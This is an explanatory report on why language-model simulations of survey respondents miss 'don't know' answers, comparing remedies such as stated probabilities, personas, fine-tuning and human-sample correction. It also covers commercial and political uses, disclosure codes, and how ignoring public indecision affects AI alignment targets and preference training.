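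A method can score higher in the F1 comparison by ignoring indecision. In the single-choice prompt, the researchers asked for "the most probable answer option", and they reduced stated probabilities to the most probable answer before scoring them. A 29 percent chance of "don't know" would disappear either way. They kept non-voters as a category but excluded people with no recorded answer to the simulated question, so the study doesn't show which method best reproduces nonresponse.

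In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict the opinions of particular groups. The most likely answer differed between stated and token probabilities on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions. They also measured entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly. Average entropy was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated probabilities and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. Token probabilities would therefore tend to understate a 29 percent chance of "don't know", while stated probabilities might overstate a 3 percent chance.

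An even spread of probabilities can also be mistaken for knowledge of a population. When one of the models, OLMo, stated probabilities without being told whom to simulate, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its answers among 66 countries and regions. OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that mixes the two:

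mixed probability = w × token probability + (1 − w) × stated probability

If the woman from Ohio has a token probability of 4 percent for "don't know" and a stated probability of 29 percent, a mixture with w = 0.3 gives her 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 29 = 21.5 percent. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture matched the model's own top answer 96 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for stated probabilities alone, but its distance from human opinion rose from 29 to 34 points. That may be acceptable for studying how a model behaves in use, but it makes estimates of public opinion worse.

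Stated probabilities are the best of the simple options, and they can be used on a question nobody has asked before. They can produce a don't-know total above zero, but there is little evidence that the total would be right. THESEUS used them, but its prompt also gave the expected range. On one of Doudkin's sets of questions, stated probabilities were substantially less accurate overall than chosen answers.

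### Personas that rarely follow politics

Another approach is to include low interest in politics in the persona. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, wanted to fix the related problem of simulated people being too ideologically consistent. In their tests, simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in human samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Real people hold more mixed views, especially if they pay little attention to politics.

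They start with an ordinary persona and then:

1. Assign a level of political engagement at random: high (25 percent of personas), moderate (35 percent) or low (40 percent).
2. Assign random priorities to six values, such as tradition and security.
3. State how the person differs from others with similar politics on each issue. Highly engaged personas never differ, moderately engaged ones differ on about half of the issues, and those with low engagement differ on about four-fifths.
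4. Sharpen the model's probabilities, so that the same persona gives much the same answer each time.
5. Adjust the totals to match human results, either overall or within each party.

Sharpening matters because the usual remedies for excessive consistency, such as a higher randomness setting, make each simulated person erratic. Of 622 people recruited online to answer policy questions, many answered again ten days later, and 8 percent of their answers crossed the middle of the scale. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model, 7 percent of answers crossed the middle under the new method, compared with 15 to 18 percent under other persona methods. The new method's correlations between unrelated issues were 1.10 times the human level, compared with 1.21 times for ordinary personas adjusted in the same way. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same level of stability, theirs had the smallest correlation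 error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. It was less successful with GPT-6.1-Sol, beating ordinary personas only when the adjustment used overall totals instead of results by party.

The study did not measure don't-know answers, and its prompt told every persona to answer with a number on the scale. Bang and colleagues write that low engagement produces "idiosyncratic but stable opinions rather than non-attitudes", so they adopt Converse's view that inattentive people have loosely connected opinions but not his view that many have none. Accordingly, the prompt describes a low-engagement persona as forming her opinions "issue by issue", then gives her positions on banks, taxes and veterans' care. Even if the prompt had offered "don't know", she would have had little reason to use it.

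Adding a "don't know" option would not be enough, because sharpening would remove most of the "don't know" answers. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, and rescales the results to total 100 percent. The woman from Ohio's 43, 28 and 29 percent would become about 89, 5 and 6 percent. Matching the totals to human results could raise the "don't know" share again, but this adjustment moves answers along an ordered scale, where "don't know" has no natural position.

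The concern behind sharpening still applies to indecision. If every persona has an independent 29 percent chance of saying "don't know" in each wave of a survey, the overall share will be right in both waves, but only 29 percent of those who say it in the first wave will say it again in the second. People who have never thought about zoning should repeat the answer more often than that.

Assigning engagement at random also limits how well these personas could reproduce indecision. A real person who ignores politics has a one in four chance of getting a simulated counterpart who follows it very closely. A researcher could instead assign engagement from survey answers about political interest, or estimate it from education and age. The simulation would then be more likely to make the right people unsure, but researchers still could not adjust its results to human totals on a new question.

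### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning a model on survey data can teach it how common each answer is, but it can't teach the frequency of an answer that researchers have deleted. One common training method minimizes this penalty:

penalty = sum over all answers of: human share × ln(human share ÷ model's probability)

Suppose people split 43 percent for keeping the zoning rules, 28 percent for limiting them and 29 percent unsure, while the model splits 59, 40 and 1 percent. The penalty is about −0.14 − 0.10 + 0.98 = 0.74, and training would mainly push the model to answer "don't know" more often. If the researcher first removes the unsure answers, the split becomes 61 to 39 for people and 60 to 40 for the model. The penalty then falls below 0.001, and training would leave the model almost unchanged.

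*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used this penalty to train models on the answers of 22 American groups. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) trained models on individual votes in Germany's 2017 election. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) trained one model on separate answers and another on whole questionnaires, then combined the two.

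| Study | Training data | Main gain | Treatment of nonresponse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 3,229 Pew questions | Answers 32–46% closer to people's than with the best untrained methods | "Refused" is a listed answer in their worked example |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | German voters and non-voters | Much better than untrained models, and level with standard statistical methods on large samples | Removed don't-know answers, invalid votes and missing votes, but kept non-voters |
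| Huang and colleagues | A European values survey and an international survey of teachers | 43% less error in combinations of answers than question-by-question training, in one test on new questions | Trained only on recorded answers from the valid options |

Suh and colleagues come closest to training on indecision, since Pew's refusals probably include some people who are unsure. But their main score averages over many questions and groups, so it can improve even if the model gets refusals wrong. They also tried training only on each group's most popular answer. With the smallest model, this reduced the distance from human answers on Pew questions from 0.173 to 0.163, while training on the percentages for all answers reduced it to 0.106. To learn how often people say "don't know", a model will therefore have to be trained on that answer's actual share, even where it is a minority answer.

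The fine-tuned models improved both on topics missing from the training data and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. This makes fine-tuning the most promising remedy for questions with no human data, at least for substantive answers. But the models learned about groups, so at best they could learn that people without a high school diploma are more often unsure, not which of those people are unsure.

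The German study shows that training can bring back an underpredicted answer. Untrained GPT-4o rarely predicted that anyone had stayed home. Models that Holtdirk and colleagues trained on a large random sample came close to the real distribution, including non-voters. When the training data came only from students or only from the state of Thuringia, the larger trained models still reproduced the overall result best. Unemployed people made up 2 percent of the sample, which was too little data, and models trained only on them did worse than untrained GPT-4o. All of these tests used the same election as the training data, so they don't show whether the models could predict abstention in another election.

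Holtdirk and colleagues also left missing answers blank in the personas, because refusing to give one's income, for example, might help predict one's vote. Such gaps might help predict don't-know answers too. A model trained on whole questionnaires could also learn that someone who was unsure about three earlier questions is likely to be unsure about the fourth. Huang and colleagues' model can't learn this from recorded opinions alone, but their method would need little change to include "don't know" as an answer.

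*Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes further gains from fine-tuning. In one project, training on about 2.9 million answers from social science experiments reduced prediction error on new experiments by 26 to 30 percent compared with GPT-4o. In another, a method that learns how opinions shift between groups reduced the human data needed by 53 to 69 percent. These gains are weak evidence of progress on indecision, because overall accuracy can improve while the don't-know share stays wrong. Fine-tuning on the kidney decisions also showed that a model can learn roughly how often people decline to choose without learning which cases lead them to do so.

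Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same surveys, one with the don't-know answers and one without, and comparing them on new questions that offer a don't-know option. The test would take few resources by the standards of this research.

### Correcting the total with a few human answers

If a researcher can afford to interview some people, she can use them to measure the simulation's error and subtract it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this with 100 human answers per question. The corrected estimate has two parts:

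corrected estimate = average of (λ × simulated answer) in a large simulated sample + average of (human answer − λ × simulated answer) among the people interviewed

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the simulation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). To estimate indecision, each don't-know answer counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. Suppose λ is 1 and 10 percent of the large simulated sample is unsure. Of the 100 people interviewed, 29 are unsure, but only 8 of their simulated counterparts are. The corrected estimate is 10 + (29 − 8) = 31 percent.

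When no simulated respondent answers "don't know", the formula gives 0 + (29 − 0) = 29 percent. The simulated respondents add nothing to this estimate, which is the result of a poll of 100 people and has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Krsteski and colleagues corrected averages rather than don't-know shares, using questions about daily calories, living standards compared with one's parents, and the Supreme Court. The simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the simulation method, and the best form of correction reduced the error to between 3 and 5 percent. The human answers accounted for most of this accuracy. The typical λ, the weight given to the simulated answers, was only 0.05 to 0.3, and the simulation added as much precision as interviewing another one to seven people, or 14 in the best case. When they divided 1,000 human answers between training and correction,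 the error was smallest with 80 percent reserved for correction.

Their living-standards question did include "not sure", but they coded it as 6, one step beyond "much worse", and averaged it with the other answers. If 60 percent of people say they are doing much better than their parents (1) and 40 percent say they aren't sure (6), the average is 3, which is also the average if everyone answers "about the same" (3). An accurate average therefore doesn't show that the method recovered the right number of unsure people.

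Correction can get the total number of don't-knows right, within sampling error, if the researcher treats "don't know" as a separate outcome. It doesn't identify which people would say they don't know, because it leaves the individual simulated answers unchanged. It can also make results for a group worse. In the calorie study, the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent, although it fell for the six other groups listed. The method also needs human answers to the same question, so it can't be used on questions people haven't yet answered.

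A researcher can also leave the simulated answers unchanged and report more uncertainty about them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method that chooses how many simulated answers to count so that the resulting margins of error are valid on average. The worse the model matches the public, the fewer answers it counts. If none of 1,500 randomly chosen people says "don't know", a pollster can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 0.2 percent. For that range to include the real 29 percent in the zoning poll, the 1,500 simulated respondents would have to count as no more than eight people. Such a wide range would reflect the uncertainty better than a narrow margin around zero, but the poll would hardly be useful.

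### Asking first whether she has an opinion

A two-step design separates having an opinion from choosing a side. The model, or another method, first estimates the chance that the person has an opinion. It then estimates her answer on the assumption that she has one:

P(answer k) = P(has an opinion) × P(k given an opinion)

P(don't know) = 1 − P(has an opinion)

Suppose the woman from Ohio has a 60 percent chance of having an opinion about zoning and, if she has one, a 70 percent chance of wanting to keep the rules. She then has a 42 percent chance (0.6 × 0.7) of answering "keep", an 18 percent chance (0.6 × 0.3) of answering "limit" and a 40 percent chance of answering "don't know". The researcher has to add these probabilities to the survey totals, because rounding the 60 percent up to "has an opinion" would remove the indecision again.

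The formula adds no information, because any three probabilities can be split up this way. The design helps only if the estimates are better when made separately. They might be, because the model has to estimate whether the woman has thought about zoning before it predicts which side she would take. The first step also doesn't need a language model, since a simple regression could estimate it from education and political interest, using surveys that recorded don't-know answers.

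The closest published test is the Czech election simulation by Neruda and colleagues, which treated turnout and party preference as two steps, but the models didn't keep them separate. GPT-4o-mini gave 2.7 percent of the personas no chance of voting and then left out party preferences for all of them, although the question was whom they would choose if they voted. The omission didn't affect the vote shares, because those preferences would have been multiplied by zero. But it suggests that a model's answer about turnout can change its answer about party preference when it gives both in one reply. Asking in separate conversations should prevent this.

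No published study seems to have tested the design on don't-know answers. Verasight's team has proposed a stage that predicts who has no attitude but hasn't reported results for it. A test would also have to account for people who hide an opinion, since the first step can only learn who expresses one. If opponents of racial integration tend to say "don't know", the design could reproduce the survey's answers perfectly and still misjudge the views of people who gave that answer.

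Statisticians have methods for handling nonresponse in ordinary surveys. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates the decision to respond and the answer together, and allows the unmeasured influences on each to be related. It then uses the answers of people who responded despite being unlikely to do so to extrapolate to people who didn't respond. This makes sense if the nonrespondents have views, but if they have none, it assigns them opinions they don't hold, just as a simulation without a don't-know option does.

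On a new question, the first step has no don't-know answers to learn from, so it must rely on older questions. Researchers could train it on thousands of past questions, leave some out, and check whether it predicts how many people were unsure about the omitted questions, and which people. A good first step would distinguish a question about zoning from one about Trump's approval without the ranges that Verasight wrote into its prompt.

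## What happens when a simulated public informs policy or campaigns?

Companies already sell simulated opinion to businesses and campaigns, and some of it has reached the public as if it came from a poll. In March 2026, the news site Axios cited a figure showing that most people trust their doctors and nurses. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the figure came from a simulation by Aaru, a New York start-up, and that Axios did not at first label it as simulated. Failing to reproduce indecision probably did little harm here, since nearly everyone has dealt with doctors. It can do more harm when the question is about a policy few people have heard of.

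### Who uses simulated publics

Gallup began testing simulated respondents with the AI company Simile. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in fall 2025, and that each simulated respondent draws on one person's answers. The first simulated answers were close enough to human ones, particularly on topics similar to those in the interviews, for Gallup to continue. Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers for its published population estimates, but may use them to pretest questions. Marlar and Ritter list five more things to test, including accuracy for subgroups and how quickly predictions go out of date, but none is specifically about don't-know answers.

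The French platform Pollitics "replaces human survey panels" with simulated people based on official statistics, according to its makers' paper, *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025). YouGov bought Yabble, a company that makes simulated respondents, in 2024. The pollster Savanta sells access to what it calls Virtual Personas.

Campaigns are also customers. Aaru advertises that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Prime Radiant, a British research company, told Key that it was building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest, street by street, what canvassers should talk about. During a UK general election campaign, Ipsos showed its AI personas statements from local candidates. Four in five then preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before, according to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*. Many real voters never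 read such statements, but every persona was given them in its prompt. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

It is harder to tell how much governments rely on simulation. Public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to policies such as zoning reform, according to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025). In Britain, *The Spectator* reported in 2025 that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with simulated voters. But Prime Radiant's co-founder, who sells these tools and so has no obvious reason to play down demand, told Key that there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacks credibility.

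### Three decisions that could go wrong

Suppose a mayor wants to merge her city's two water boards. A simulated poll finds 62 percent in favor and 38 percent opposed, so she claims a mandate and schedules a vote for next month. A poll of people finds 31 percent in favor, 19 percent opposed and 50 percent who don't know. The simulation matches the balance among people with an opinion, but fewer than a third of residents support the merger, and half may form a view only when their water bills change. If she had seen the second poll, the mayor might have held public hearings first. On Verasight's zoning question, the simulation also put the wrong side ahead, so it would have appeared to give a mayor a mandate for a policy that more people opposed than supported.

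Leaving out indecision can also make an issue look divisive when most people have no preference. Suppose a town council is considering moving the Saturday market to another square. Simulated residents split 52 to 48, and the council drops the plan to avoid a fight. Among real residents offered a "no preference" option, 85 percent choose it, 8 percent prefer the old square and 7 percent prefer the new one. The council could pick the cheaper square and talk to the stallholders, who may care a great deal. A "don't know" option alone might not reveal the residents' indifference, because people may know all about the plan and still have no preference. The survey needs a "no preference" option or a separate question about how much the issue matters to people.

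A simulated poll can also hide how little people know about an issue. An election office might have to decide whether to mail every household a booklet before a referendum on a new voting system. If 55 percent of people say they don't know how they would vote, the office has good reason to pay for the booklet and perhaps to delay the referendum. A simulated poll that splits 51 to 49 with nobody unsure suggests a close contest between voters who have made up their minds. The simulated answers may also reflect the model's knowledge of voting systems, which most of the public lacks. Even a poll of real people needs a follow-up question, since some who say "don't know" have read a lot and are torn. Officials most need to be warned about public uncertainty when a proposal is new, and Verasight found that simulation fails on most novel questions.

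These examples are invented. Campaigns and governments have little reason to publish the simulations they use, so outsiders can't easily tell how often such errors have affected real decisions.

### When parties may use simulated focus groups

A focus group is a small discussion, usually of six to ten people, that a party or researcher convenes to hear how voters talk about an issue. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may replace those people with simulated ones. The rules depend first on what the party wants to learn. A party that wants to understand how voters form their views needs real people, even for a small decision. Simulation may help if the party wants to compare messages it has already written, but the rules become stricter as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

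| Purpose | Cost of a mistake | Minimum the rules call for |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how voters form views | Any | A human group, with AI only assisting |
| Compare messages | Low: internal brainstorming | Personas invented by a model or based on voter data |
| Compare messages | Moderate: reversible choices, such as scheduling | Personas based on voter data, preferably checked with people |
| Compare messages | High: paid advertising or voter targeting | Personas checked with people, plus human groups or experiments before launch |

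Novelli and colleagues insist on real people mainly because models tend to produce moderate, agreeable participants who drift back toward the model's usual manner and leave out minority views. Indecision is another reason to use real people. Novelli and colleagues note that focus groups can draw out people who feel they have little to say until the discussion starts. A party listening to such a group can hear someone move from "I've never thought about it" to a tentative opinion, and learn which argument moved her. It can't observe that change in a simulated participant who starts with an opinion.

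They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages for swing voters. Simulated groups favor message A but question its credibility, and they show little interest in C. Human groups also doubt A's credibility, but for different reasons, and respond most strongly to B, which the party adopts. The party then uses simulation to look for weaknesses in B and tests the revised message on people before buying advertisements.

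This procedure protects the party from a bad message that did well in the simulation. It offers less protection against losing a good message that did badly, because the party never tests the eliminated messages on people. If simulated voters all have firm views on the issue behind message C, they may dismiss an explanation that undecided people would have welcomed. A party could guard against this by sending one randomly chosen rejected message to the human groups.

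Novelli and colleagues also worry that a party faction could keep commissioning simulations, which take only hours, until it gets the result it wants. Staff who stop running human groups may also lose the skill of interpreting them. The researchers recommend having different people commission and interpret a simulation, with outside audits where the stakes are high. They would ban some uses, such as simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party or testing messages meant to discourage people from voting. They base these rules on earlier research and principles of risk regulation, and don't test whether parties that follow them make better decisions.

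### Checking a model first

An organization may want to know whether a model is worth trying before paying for human data to compare it with. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) offers three inexpensive checks. The paper applies them to a content moderation task in which models playing men or women rated how much a claim could harm particular groups. Some of the 160 claims were about divisive topics, such as abortion and illegal immigration, and others were harmless, such as "A circle is round."

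One check is for logical consistency. If simulated women rate a claim's harm at 4 on average and simulated men rate it at 3, the average person can't rate it at 5. Mistral Large failed this check on all four divisive topics. The latest of three versions of GPT-3.5 passed only on abortion. Llama 3 and Amazon's Titan each passed on two topics, though sometimes only with certain prompt wordings.

Another check is whether answers stay the same when a company updates its model. Neumann and colleagues ran this check only on GPT-3.5. Between June 2023 and January 2024, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about 2 points, which a pollster might have reported as a shift in opinion.

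The last check compares the answers with what people who know the subject would expect. Men and women should agree about circles and, judging from earlier surveys, differ about abortion. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large showed no clear difference on either topic, while Titan and all three versions of GPT-3.5 showed a difference on both. So every model failed half of this check, and none passed all the checks.

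The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results don't show how current models would perform, but an organization can repeat the checks on any model. It should also add a check for indecision, because a simulated public in which everyone has an opinion could pass the other three. For example, it could ask about an invented organization such as the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation" and offer "don't know" as an answer. Few people in the German survey judged the foundation when they had that option. A model whose personas nearly all gave an opinion would be a poor choice for measuring support for an obscure policy.

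### Filling in the answers people left blank

Researchers can also use models to fill gaps in a survey of real people, a practice called imputation. If a woman answers 30 questions but skips one, the model predicts her missing answer from her other answers and those of similar people. Statisticians have done this for decades without language models. Good methods fill each gap several times with different plausible answers, so that the final margin of error reflects the uncertainty about the missing answers.

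Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on more than 5 million filled-in answers from American and German surveys. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered, deleted half of the answers and used each method to fill them in. They then estimated how strongly the answers were related to political ideology. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. The table shows how often the intervals did so on 140 Pew questions, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the language model.

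| Method | Deleted at random | Deletion depended on ideology | Deletion depended on the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, given only the person's details | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Language model, also shown 100 similar people's answers | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Standard statistical imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| No imputation, leaving out people with gaps | 96% | 91% | 89% |

Examples from similar people helped the language model a lot, but it still did no better than the standard method and used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the standard method as the default. They also found that the usual accuracy scores for simulated respondents were a poor guide to which method filled gaps well.

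All of these methods assume that the missing answer is one the person could have given. That was true in the experiment, because the researchers had deleted real answers. In an actual survey, it depends on why the answer is missing. The assumption is reasonable if a web page failed to load, if the survey asked only a random half of the sample, or if the question asks for a fact such as age. It is also fairly safe on a familiar subject where nearly everyone has a view.

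If a person refuses to answer because her view is unpopular, that view may differ from those of otherwise similar people who responded. The table's last column covers this case, in which whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Some opponents of racial integration who told pollsters "don't know" would belong in this category, and imputing their answers from people who responded would tend to count too many of them as supporters.

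If a respondent has no opinion, the researcher has no missing opinion to fill in. Suppose 1,000 people are asked about a new bill: 400 support it, 300 oppose it and 300 leave the question blank. Filling in every blank in the same proportions gives 57 percent support. But if 200 of the 300 have no opinion and only 100 skipped the question by accident, the best estimate fills in only those 100, which gives 46 percent in favor, 34 percent opposed and 20 percent with no opinion. The first estimate shows a majority only because the researcher assigned opinions to people who had none. A don't-know answer should therefore normally stay in the data as an answer, and a researcher who fills in skipped questions should publish the result with and without the additions.

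Imputing answers also raises an ethical objection. Under the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), participants may freely decide whether to answer any question. An imputed total doesn't force anyone to answer, but attaching a predicted view on abortion to the record of a particular woman who declined to give one comes close to overriding her choice.

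### The case for simulation

Simulation is fast and cheaper than many surveys. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). Online panels of volunteers cost much less, so the saving is sometimes smaller. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) adds that simulated people "always pick up the phone", so a campaign can test dozens of small changes to a policy. This convenience also means that the simulation leaves out nonresponse.

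Simulated totals can also be close to human ones. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, describes a comparison led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University. They gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK, recruited through seven online services, and to a simulated audience made by the company Electric Twin. The simulated results closely matched those of the human panels. Comparing the simulation with several panels is fairer than expecting it to agree perfectly with a single poll, because human samples recruited in different ways also differ from one another. But a close overall match doesn't show whether the simulation reproduced don't-know answers.

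Testing a questionnaire is the safest use of simulated respondents. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), an AAPOR task force report, describes running them through a draft to find questions that lead to the wrong page or combinations of answers that trap people in a loop. Their opinions hardly need to be realistic for this purpose, but realism matters when the researcher wants to know whether people will understand a question, because simulated respondents who answer everything will make an incomprehensible question look fine. The task force considers simulated answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people altogether.

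The strongest reply to the criticism in this section is that human polls create opinions too. Some Americans gave a view on the fictitious Public Affairs Act, and any pollster who left out "don't know" could give a mayor a false mandate on her water boards. Human focus groups also have flaws. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the campaign scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley says focus groups left out the poor and the rich and included too many white and middle-class people.

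This is a good argument against treating human polls as the truth, but it doesn't make the two methods equal. A pollster who suspects people are guessing can add a don't-know option, and people with no view can choose it, as many did in the German survey. A researcher can add the same option to a simulation, but when simulated respondents ignore it, as they did on zoning, she learns about the model, not the public. Stromer-Galley also fears a feedback effect, in which politicians get their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it until the public believes it.

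### What professional codes require

AAPOR rewrote its code in June 2026 to deal with simulated respondents. Under the new rules, only humans count as participants, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. They must identify any AI-generated cases in a study, explain how they produced them, and give the number of human responses. They must also disclose the exact questions and answer options, any imputation, what the AI did, and at which steps people checked its work. The labeling rules would have covered the figure in Axios. However, the code binds AAPOR's members, and a start-up or news site can ignore it.

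Neither the code nor AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires researchers to report a don't-know rate. A compliant release shows whether "don't know" was an option, but not necessarily how many chose it. The requirement to explain how the answers were generated should at least reveal instructions like those in Verasight's THESEUS prompt, which told the model how common "don't know" ought to be. AAPOR also expects members to give other researchers access to their data on request, but members may withhold it for up to a year, by which time the policy or campaign decision may already have been made.

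The revised international code for market and opinion research (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) takes a similar approach. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there was. When they publish findings, they must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a significant role. The code has no rule on don't-know rates either, but researchers must apply it together with ESOMAR's other guidelines, including one on published opinion polls, so pollsters may have to report more than the code itself requires.

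Both codes would therefore let the mayor's consultant report 62 percent support for merging the water boards, as long as he says the respondents were simulated. The mayor would know where the number came from, but not that half the city had no opinion. To tell her that, the consultant would have to ask some residents, offer "don't know" as an answer, and report the share who chose it beside the simulated figure.

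## What should an AI be aligned to when many people have no opinion?

Early in 2026, a survey of 1,330 US adults asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were not sure or didn't answer. Excluding the last group raises support for federal leadership to 78 percent. The same survey asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and only 1 percent were unsure.

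A company that wants its AI to reflect public opinion must decide how to treat the 33 percent. This is part of choosing an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or distribution of opinions that developers train an AI to match or judge it against. Developers can match a model's answers to survey results, ask the public to help write the model's rules, or train the model on people's choices between answers.

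### Opinions about an issue and opinions about an AI

Benchmarks such as OpinionQA treat survey results as a target, though they often leave out people who gave no opinion. Suh and colleagues trained models on survey percentages, but their goal was to predict how groups would answer, not to give a public chatbot its values.

Survey matching has another weakness as a target, because a person's view on an issue may differ from her view on how an AI should discuss it. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people from 19 countries what a good chatbot answer should contain. When the question was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average favored answers that gave arguments on both sides and opposed answers that took a clear, one-sided stance. Someone can want a neutral chatbot despite having a firm opinion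 on basic income. Even people with no opinion on it can have firm views about how the chatbot should answer, and a developer who needs to know those views has to ask about them directly.

### Rules written with the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 US adults directly what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on one another's proposals (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

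Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each proposal then received a score:

score = chance that a member of group A agrees × chance that a member of group B agrees

The researchers took the highest-scoring proposals until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of rules at the time. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 percent agreement in each group (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72).

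Taken literally, this formula counts a pass against a proposal as much as a "disagree". Suppose that in both groups 80 percent agree with a proposal, 5 percent disagree and 15 percent pass. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the proposal fails. Without the passes, agreement would be 94 percent and the score 0.89, so the proposal would become a rule. A simulated public that never passed could therefore approve rules that would fail with real people because some of them are unsure.

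*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but adopting a proposal takes much more than a majority, and the smaller group can block one that the larger group likes. The process is cautious about adding rules, but leaving a rule out doesn't make the AI neutral, because its other training will determine what it does when the situation comes up.

The voters also probably included few of the people least likely to have an opinion. After pilot studies produced poor data, Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. They expected little bias because 58 percent of Americans had already heard of or used ChatGPT, but the other 42 percent had not. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 42 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure who should lead on regulation, compared with 28 percent of heavy users.

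The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But this was an experiment, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the current rules for its Claude models as the company's own vision. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits people inside and outside the company and several Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that a very thorough company document seems to resolve questions that should stay open to public deliberation. The objection is strongest where much of the public hasn't yet formed a view, because a detailed rule can make a question look settled before most people have considered it.

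OpenAI starts from its own rules, the Model Spec, and looks for places where the public disagrees with them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each of a series of requests, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI then changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

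When a researcher proposed a change, a model read the reasons participants had given for their rankings and judged whether they supported the change, opposed it or didn't comment on it. Participants had never seen the proposed change, so "didn't comment" can't be treated as "don't know". OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them. To learn how many had no view, it would have had to go back and ask. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment to gather public feedback.

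### What happens to ties

Many AI companies also train models on people's choices between two answers. People who find both answers equally good may be able to record a tie, and the developer then has to decide what a tie means.

In *CoVal*, which built on the same OpenAI study, participants could rank answers as equal. Hitzig and colleagues used the participants' criteria to score new answers and found that, excluding ties, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. If 45 of 100 people had ranked two answers as equal, a 60 percent success rate would cover only the other 55, with 33 correct predictions and 22 wrong ones.

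Participants also rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Here indifference does affect the result, because a rating of 0 pulls the average toward zero. But, as with any rating scale, the average alone doesn't show whether the public is indifferent or divided.

Training can greatly magnify a small lead. A common approach, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score based on how often people prefer it:

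chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Training then pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If the model gave A and B equally often at the start and training works perfectly, the result is:

ratio of A to B after training = (people preferring A ÷ people preferring B)^(1/β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 30 of 100 people prefer A, 25 prefer B and 45 call it a tie. Suppose also that β is 0.1, so the exponent is 10. The table adds a simulated public in which nobody calls it a tie.

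| Treatment of ties | A to B in the data | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 30 to 25 | 86% |
| Counted as half for each answer | 52.5 to 47.5 | 73% |
| Simulated public without ties | 60 to 40 | 98% |

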